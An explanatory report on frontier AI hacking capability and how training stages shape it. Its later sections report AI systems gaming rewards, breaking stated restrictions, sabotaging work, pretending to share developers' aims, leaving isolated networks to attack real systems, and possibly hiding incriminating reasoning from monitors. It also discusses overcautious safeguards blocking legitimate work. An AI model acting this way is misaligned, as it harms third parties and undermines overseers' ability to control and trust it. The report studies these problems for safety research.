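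The two scores appear to be comparable. OpenAI changed its test set-up between o3 and GPT-5, so a comparison that started with o3 would also measure the change in the test. OpenAI has published a score of 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a newer model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Either the newer model was worse or OpenAI scored it differently. Anthropic has also published different scores for the same model. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in Anthropic's launch post, according to Epoch AI, and 47.0% in the system card for Opus 5. That gap of about ten points is as large as many of the differences between models that people try to explain, so it is safest to compare only scores that a company published together.

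### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The most useful public comparison is between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, because the developer, the model and the tests all stayed the same. Companies seldom publish the results needed for such a comparison. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, for example, mentions near-final and final checkpoints with the same base model, but gives most results only for the final one.

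AISI used an early checkpoint in its first evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic later gave AISI a newer one. AISI ran both checkpoints on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, which it describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Runs completed | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
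| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The earlier checkpoint's failure there is weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment, because AISI found that it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems.

The newer checkpoint's six completions of The Last Ones, against the older one's three, are weak evidence of improvement by themselves. If the two checkpoints were equally good at this range and the nine completions fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). The same calculation for Cooling Tower gives 21%. The two results together are more convincing because both favour the newer checkpoint. If the checkpoints were equally good at each range, a difference as large as 3 completions against 9 in total would occur about 7% of the time. AISI would need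 about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

Even if the completion rate did double, slightly better reliability on familiar steps could explain it. By the same simple calculation as in the earlier 32-step example, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough. Cooling Tower is a better test for a new ability because the earlier checkpoint never finished it, but that checkpoint made only ten attempts, too few to show that it couldn't.

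Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Such an index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The best models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partner companies in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5.

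Those figures help explain why people disagreed about Mythos Preview in the spring. Some critics argued that it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was about right for the early checkpoint. Several of the tests people first used to compare the two models were also close to saturation, which hid much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and the April version.

By the central estimates, the training between the two checkpoints improved the model about as much as the best models improve in four months. The intervals are wide, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The index does not independently confirm AISI's result, because it includes AISI's ranges, which are among the four tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. The other three are ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, so the lead does not depend only on 20 runs of a simulated network.

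Neither AISI nor Epoch AI reports what training Anthropic did between the checkpoints. It was most likely late post-training. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps of a network attack, so it must already have had a good deal of post-training, and developers don't usually return to pretraining at that point. Anthropic could, however, have repeated the post-training from an updated pretrained model and kept the name. Even if the whole difference came from reinforcement learning, the training tasks could have been in programming, security or both, so the comparison doesn't help decide between Millidge's explanation and Anthropic's.

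Two checkpoints of one model should have the same number of weights, so a difference in size can't explain why the newer one is better. About four of the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend would then have a cause other than size. Size may still explain the rest, or explain why the later training worked so well. The early checkpoint was already level with the best model OpenAI released that month.

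GPT-5.5's results also make it less likely that the gains came from something only Anthropic did. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took the results as a sign that recent progress was not limited to one model family.

### Security versions of general models

Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI has released four models in 2026 specifically for security work. OpenAI made the two most recent by training general models further, so each shares its pretraining and most of its post-training with the general model it came from. OpenAI has not disclosed how much extra training it did or whether it used SFT, reinforcement learning or both.

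The most complete results are for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, develop exploit chains and refuse fewer requests (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600.

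GPT-5.6-Cyber refused far fewer offensive requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 95.0% of a set of requests for advanced offensive work, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the external safeguards off for approved users. Some of the improvement on ExploitGym may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than new skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens, which alone could raise its scores.

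GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, followed in November. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI calls the model "a major leap in security research" and reports that it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Neither model could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, but without a matching search by GPT-6 Astra, that number doesn't show what the extra training added.

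Replacing one general model with the next had a much larger effect. Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges. The challenges use current software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no set route to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
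| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra also solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, so the security training did not change the rating in either case.

These pairs show the value of additional security training, which seems to be small and uneven except on long tasks. They don't show how good GPT-6 Astra would be without any security training, because the general models may already have had plenty of it. In February 2026, OpenAI directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities, and it may have done the same with the general models that followed. A model that has already practised on many security tasks will probably gain less from more of them than a model that has never seen one, so these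 results don't show that security training hardly matters. The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may come closer to showing how a model performs without security training.

### How far behind open models are

Millidge predicts that existing open base models, given similar training, would probably match Mythos Preview by April 2027. Checking this prediction is another way to test the explanations.

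Two organisations have measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with the earlier closed models that perform about as well. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks that each test a specific skill. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This may slightly overestimate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

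The second measurement uses Epoch AI's index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that date is late March to late April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so this estimate can't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it or only with the models just before it.

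AISI's figures suggest a later date. They come from comparisons with models that were close to the trend, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, closed models on the trend would reach its level in about November 2026. Open models following 4 to 7 months behind would reach it between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because it combines two different measures and the 7-month lead could be anything from 3 to 13 months. It puts Millidge's deadline near the early end of the range.

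Open models can already do some of what made Mythos Preview stand out. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox tests, but the two sets of tests differ too much in their fixes, budgets and targets to compare success rates directly.

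Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models on general benchmarks, about half the lag Barry found for hacking. If hacking ability followed general ability, the two lags should be similar. The difference may mean closed developers do something extra for hacking, as Millidge suspected. But the two estimates were made about six weeks apart, use different methods and have different models in the lead.

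Another possible reason is that hacking tests include more long tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. We would expect this pattern if open models had the individual skills but less practice at long runs, which would point to agentic reinforcement learning. However, AISI cautions that it can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are few ranges.

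An open model that matches Mythos Preview by April 2027 will support Millidge's explanation only if its developer did not need a new, much larger base model. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Millidge guesses that Mythos Preview has 10 to 20 trillion, which would make it 13 to 27 times as large. If a model of GLM-5.2's size matched Mythos Preview, that would be strong evidence that a much larger model isn't necessary.

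Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, makes even that outcome ambiguous. Zhuo and colleagues used a simple form of it in CTF-Dojo, and a developer could do the same with a closed model's successful runs. The open model might then match Mythos Preview on a much smaller base, even though finding the solutions had required a large model. Its developer would also not have needed the hacking tasks and infrastructure that Millidge thought other companies lacked.

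## Whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to get around restrictions

More capable models are not consistently more or less likely to try to get past a restriction when nobody has asked them to. Anthropic tested eight of its models on simulated coding tasks that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the weaker models, tried to cross it in 70% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5 tried in 59%. Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, never tried. Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the stronger GPT-6 Astra went out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the AISI simulations described earlier. Something in training other than what makes a model more capable must therefore explain how inclined it is to break rules.

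### How rewarding results can favour shortcuts

Agentic reinforcement learning usually rewards the result of an attempt, and the program that checks the result can't always detect how the model got it. A model can therefore score well in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without fixing the program.

Suppose a model solves a hard task as intended in 2% of its attempts, takes a shortcut in 10% and fails in the other 88%, and that the intended solution and the shortcut both earn a reward of 1. In a batch of eight attempts, the model has a 15% chance of producing at least one intended solution and a 57% chance of producing at least one shortcut. If training makes both more likely in the same proportion until the failures disappear, the developer will see the success rate rise from 12% to 100%, but the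 model will be taking the shortcut in 83% of its attempts and using the intended solution in 17%.

A better checker may help less than expected. If it catches half of the shortcuts, a shortcut earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for the intended solution. But the model still takes shortcuts five times as often as it finds the intended solution, so at the start of training shortcuts produce 2.5 times as much total reward. If a bug has made the intended solution impossible, training can reward only shortcuts.

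Reinforcement learning can favor breaking a restriction that appears in the instructions but has no effect on the reward, because an attempt that breaks the rule and succeeds earns 1, while one that respects it and fails earns 0. The developer can subtract a penalty for breaking the rule, but it has to exceed the difference in reward between the best forbidden strategy and the best permitted one. If those strategies earn 1.0 and 0.7, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves the forbidden strategy ahead, so the penalty must be above 0.3.

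### The same model with and without a penalty

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to get around restrictions, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. The model could finish every task within the rules but could earn more reward by breaking them. In one family of tasks, it had jobs to complete and a limit on how many requests it could send to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing prevented the model from exceeding it, and it could complete more jobs by doing so.

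One copy of the model received reward only for the work it completed. A second copy received the same reward, minus 1 if it broke a rule at any point. Both copies had the same instructions and reinforcement learning method. In the table, a profitable violation is a run in which the model broke a rule and earned more than it could have by any permitted strategy.

| Result on the request tasks | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward with penalty |
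|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed when extra requests were allowed (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Each percentage comes from 48 attempts. The rise from 12.5% to 70.8% and the gap between 70.8% and 0% are both far too large to be due to chance. The fall from 12.5% to 0% is less certain because it is a difference of only six runs. In the last row, where extra requests were allowed, the model trained with the penalty did nearly as much work as the one trained without it, so the penalty had not simply made it overly cautious. However, a developer who looked only at the work completed would have preferred the model that broke the rules.

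A model can learn to break rules even when only a quarter of its training tasks reward violations. After the same amount of practice on each mixture, the profitable violation rate was 18.8% when a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations and 81.3% when all of them did. But when Shen kept training on the mixture with a quarter, the rate had reached 97.9% after 128 updates, so mixing in harmless tasks had only delayed the result. Adding the penalty after a model had already learned to break the rules reduced the violations but did not remove them.

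The experiment can't measure how often real training rewards violations, because Shen designed the tasks to reward them. But it is very good evidence that the same training method can produce very different behaviour depending on the reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar result for models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Models rewarded only for outcomes learned the tasks but broke rules, such as a requirement to check a condition before acting. When training included a penalty for breaking rules along the way, models kept a high success rate and almost all of their runs had no violations.

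### Following a frontier model through training

Small models on purpose-built tasks may behave differently from a commercial model on ordinary ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The study examined whether the model would do what it believed its grader rewarded, even if its user or developer wanted something else.

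The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style and subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's. A model that always follows the grader scores 100 points, one that ignores both preferences scores 0, and one that always follows the other authority scores −100.

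The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the researchers put two other authorities in conflict, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small, so the model had not just become more responsive to all preferences.

After testing the model on coding style, which is harmless, the researchers repeated the test on a task that the model could complete only by using a tool it had promised not to use. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task, while the early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning at a leading company can make a model more likely to break a rule. But it comes from a single run and can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning in general from that of flaws in the run's tasks.

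### Whether reward hacking spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reported that learning to cheat on coding tests also made a model behave badly elsewhere, which is much more serious than the cheating itself. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents. They then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

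The documents alone did not make the model misbehave. When it learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, its scores on tests of other bad behaviour worsened sharply. It sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims, although it had not been trained to do either. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third, the model still cheated, but its other behaviour no longer worsened, perhaps because it was no longer learning to do something forbidden.

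In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models. They also added a control in which they ran the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks but removed the ways to cheat.

All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the ways to do it, even though the instructions also told them not to. When the information came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. The larger Olmo model became clearly worse than its control. One run of the smaller Olmo model gave bad responses 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but most of that came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%. The average on the other five was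 about 2.4%. This model's control had also drifted slightly towards bad behaviour, which makes the comparison less clear.

Golechha and colleagues also found that the invented documents made two of the models worse before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. Reward hacking is therefore easy to teach, but how far it spreads seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

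Anthropic has since tested whether learning to cheat in training also makes a model more willing to hack. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on real training tasks that it knew a model could cheat on, then tested it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack. The exploits were deliberately easy, so that the test would measure willingness and not skill. The version trained to cheat attacked an outside company in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%), while none of the eight production models tested did so in any run. The checkpoint it was trained from had also never carried out an unauthorised attack in Anthropic's simulations, so the cheating tasks are a likely cause. But Anthropic was deliberately trying to produce a bad model, and normal training includes much work to find and remove such tasks.

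### Differences between released models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model. It post-trained V3 largely with supervised fine-tuning, according to Thaman, and made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

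This rules out pretraining as the source of the difference, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. The rest of the post-training also differed, and R1-Zero may have cheated more partly because it lacked V3's other training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman describes as trained with reinforcement learning as part of a broader process, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

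Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did take shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, at rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. The rate rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts as they were. We would expect this from the example with 2% and 10%, since a harder task makes honest success rarer and the shortcut relatively more attractive. Closing off the shortcuts cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman changed the tasks only during testing, so these results show how much cheating depends on opportunity, but they don't show whether a model trained on such tasks would cheat less elsewhere.

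### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their tasks got out of their isolated network and into systems belonging to others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Shen cites the incident as a case where the intended boundary was clear but nobody had anticipated how the agents would cross it.

The four incidents Anthropic assessed also began with security tests. The company had told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic first thought the models had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. After a closer look, it concluded that they had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed part of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged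 more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so we can't use the scan to estimate how often models do this when they face an impossible task and have an open connection.

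In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which Claude acted on real websites without authorisation. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Incidents like these don't show which stage of training caused the behavior, and the instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during a test by AISI. AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the open internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause.

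### Reinforcement learning that reduces the tendency

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to respect restrictions. Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios to measure the biased reasoning behind the incidents. Another model scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and about 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.9 early on and finished at about 1.6.

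Anthropic thinks part of the improvement comes from tasks it designed to teach the model limits. In one kind, the company makes an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training because it worried that they made the model lazy, a decision it now considers a mistake.

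To test the effect, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained it again with more of these tasks. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the new version about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Both versions came from the same checkpoint, so the difference between them must come from the later training. Even the released version scored slightly better than the checkpoint, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make this problem worse.

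Anthropic also looked for milder forms of biased reasoning during training. The most common was deciding that the tests wouldn't check something, which made up 42% of the flagged cases. Such reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of training attempts and did not become more common as training continued. In Mythos Preview, it fell from 4.1% to 2.1%. However, a model could learn to stop writing such thoughts down. Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

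OpenAI's results point in the same direction. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect its authorised scope, and the model went outside it in 0.07% of the company's test runs, down from 5.51%. The earlier figure can't be GPT-6 Astra's rate, because Astra never went outside its scope in these runs. It is most likely the rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's previous security model.

If so, the improvement came mainly from whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the general models from which it made the two security versions. Astra already stayed within scope, so the extra security training could not improve its result on this test. Still, it is encouraging that more practice at hacking hardly increased how much the model went out of scope. But OpenAI attributes Astra's greater respect for restrictions to work at several training stages, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone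 is unknown.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of that drop could reflect misbehaviour that is harder to detect. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that stays within its limits in one test may not do so in another.

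### The method, the reward or the task

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to get around restrictions depends on whether breaking a restriction earns more reward than respecting it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that kept the training method the same and changed one other thing. Shen changed only the reward, and the rate of profitable violations ended at 70.8% or zero depending on which reward was used. Golechha and colleagues removed the ways to cheat from the tasks, and at least the larger Olmo model behaved better than the version that had learned to cheat. Anthropic added tasks that reward a model for stopping, and the same checkpoint developed less biased reasoning.

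A developer can create that situation with a reward that ignores how the model got its result, or with a task that makes the honest solution impossible or much harder to find than the shortcut. The two causes are hard to separate in practice because a flaw in a task does no harm in training unless the model can earn reward by exploiting it.

The training method still matters because reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, can discover and strengthen shortcuts that nobody put in the training data. But other training stages can also affect how readily a model gets around restrictions. Anthropic found in 2025 that further training on documents about reward hacking changed how often a model did it, although the experiment used a large volume of such text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that once small open models had tools, they sometimes got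 around a rule to satisfy a user, without being told to evade it. Models may therefore have some tendency to put the task ahead of the rules before any agentic reinforcement learning, which then increases or reduces it.

A model's ability to break rules can also affect its tendency to do so. A model that is better at finding flaws will find shortcuts in its training tasks that earlier models missed, so training on tasks that were safe for one model may teach its successor to cheat. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and developers can't assume that old tasks still reward the same behavior when they reuse them.

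## What can be controlled at each training stage

A developer can intervene at every stage of training, but the effect depends on where hacking ability comes from. Removing security text from pretraining makes most sense if models rely on specialist facts they have read, whereas leaving hacking tasks out of training makes most sense if Millidge is right that models learn to hack by practising. If the ability follows from general programming skill, neither will achieve much, and the developer has to limit what a model can access during training and what people can do with it afterwards.

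### Filtering the training text

Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of mid-training text, and compared models trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data.

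Their filter has two steps. A program flags every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, then a small classifier checks the flagged documents and clears the harmless ones. In pretraining, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Even with both steps, filtering takes less than 1% as much computation as training.

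The filtered models did no better than chance on one of the two tests of dangerous knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 24,000 documents covering the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

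The 300 million tokens are a small amount, about 0.06% of what the models had trained on, and each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think an attacker would lack good data rather than computing power, because the team that built the dataset and its tests reported spending over $200,000. Data is a much smaller obstacle for hacking. Open-source software is free to download, a program can check whether an exploit works, and Zhuo and colleagues improved three models at CTF tasks with only 486 successful runs.

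The result may also not carry over because much of hacking ability probably depends on a different kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as facts about a particular virus. But ordinary programming text is full of lessons that also help with hacking. A model that learns why a program should check the length of its input learns how to prevent a common flaw, and also what to look for in other people's code. A filter strict enough to remove such lessons would leave a model that programs badly.

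The filtered models did well on the dangerous questions when given a passage that contained the answer. An agent attacking a program can often recover many of the facts a filter had removed by reading the source code, running the program and looking up its documentation.

Filtering might still weaken the last part of exploit development. Turning a browser flaw into a full exploit can depend on obscure details that mostly appear in specialist write-ups, which are much easier to find and remove than everything that teaches programming. The filter might not need to catch every write-up. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with tiny arithmetic models, reinforcement learning failed to extend a skill to a setting that was present but very rare in the pretraining text. This case for filtering depends on part of the scale explanation, that larger models hack better because they retain more of their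 pretraining text. To test this, researchers could pretrain two strong models, one without the write-ups, give both the same post-training and run them on a test like ExploitBench. Models with 6.9 billion parameters would probably be too small for this comparison, because they would fail with or without the write-ups.

The filter would also hurt defenders, because the same write-ups explain how to patch a flaw or recognise an attack. Cisco and Alibaba added security text in mid-training to build models for defenders, and much of the Cisco model's skill at analysing flaws probably comes from that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could reduce this harm by keeping the removed material in a database and giving only trusted users access, since a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. This works only if the company keeps control of the model, because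 anyone who downloads an open model can supply the documents themselves.

A developer also has to choose the filter before pretraining, when it can only guess how well the finished model will hack. Correcting a mistake may mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage. Filtering only the mid-training data is cheaper to reverse, but the model keeps whatever it learned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the mid-training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material.

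### Leaving hacking out of post-training

Leaving hacking tasks out of post-training is much simpler than filtering. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 5, which finds flaws almost as well as Claude Mythos 5 but turns far fewer of them into working exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes this gap as deliberate, but a difference in size between the two models could also explain it. The gap suits most defenders, who need to find and fix flaws more often than exploit them.

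Opus 5 shows no similar gap in attacks on whole networks. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model includes results from Doing Life, an AISI range that resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had finished the range, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model AISI had tested. On average, it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. AISI judged the three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they have access. If leaving out cyber tasks weakened Opus 5, it did so mainly in exploit development.

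Omission can't do more than this if practice at ordinary programming transfers to hacking, and Opus 5's large gains over Opus 4.8 suggest it does. Even practice at office tasks made Mehta and colleagues' model better at fixing software. To prevent this transfer, a developer would have to stop improving the model's programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, instead of relying on omission.

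A developer can also try to reduce cyber capability during training. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* states that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means reducing cyber ability more than other abilities. That announcement does not describe the method or the size of the effect.

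On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also describes the two Opus models as similar in cyber ability. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at software engineering, so the reduction may have cancelled out a gain in cyber ability that better programming would otherwise have brought.

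This is weak evidence, though. A difference of 0.7 points on CyberGym is about 11 tasks and could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and Anthropic had not mentioned trying to reduce that skill. Mythos Preview is a poor baseline because it was more capable in general. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the attempted reduction, on tests of both exploit development and reproducing flaws.

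Even a successful reduction in capability may not last if others can train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities instead of removing them, so a little relevant training brings them back. Leaving practice out of training is no more durable, since someone else can add it later. The company behind a closed model decides who may fine-tune it, so the problem arises mainly if someone steals the weights, but the developer of an open model has no such control after release.

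If Millidge is right that most developers lack the tasks and infrastructure for training on hacking, restricting access to both could slow these developers down. A company could limit which staff and partners may use its hacking environments, and firms that sell training environments could check their customers. But much of the material is already public. Researchers from several universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built ExploitGym as a public test, and Muzsai and colleagues generated their practice puzzles by computer. Restricting such material would also hurt people who use it to evaluate models or train defensive ones. Restrictions are more promising for the most realistic environments, which are hard to replace; AISI and SpecterOps needed five months to build Zero Energy.

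Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its ability in place, so this control does not depend on which training stage produced the ability. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies also add separate programs that watch for misuse. For Opus 5, a detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to another model, which helps decide whether to block them.

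These safeguards affect defenders more visibly, because they can block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might stop long tasks that don't appear to involve security. Anthropic tried to reduce the disruption by letting every Opus 5 user search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, because attackers are more likely to have only that form. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

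### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show one way to control the training process itself. They follow in part from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. Under this policy, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

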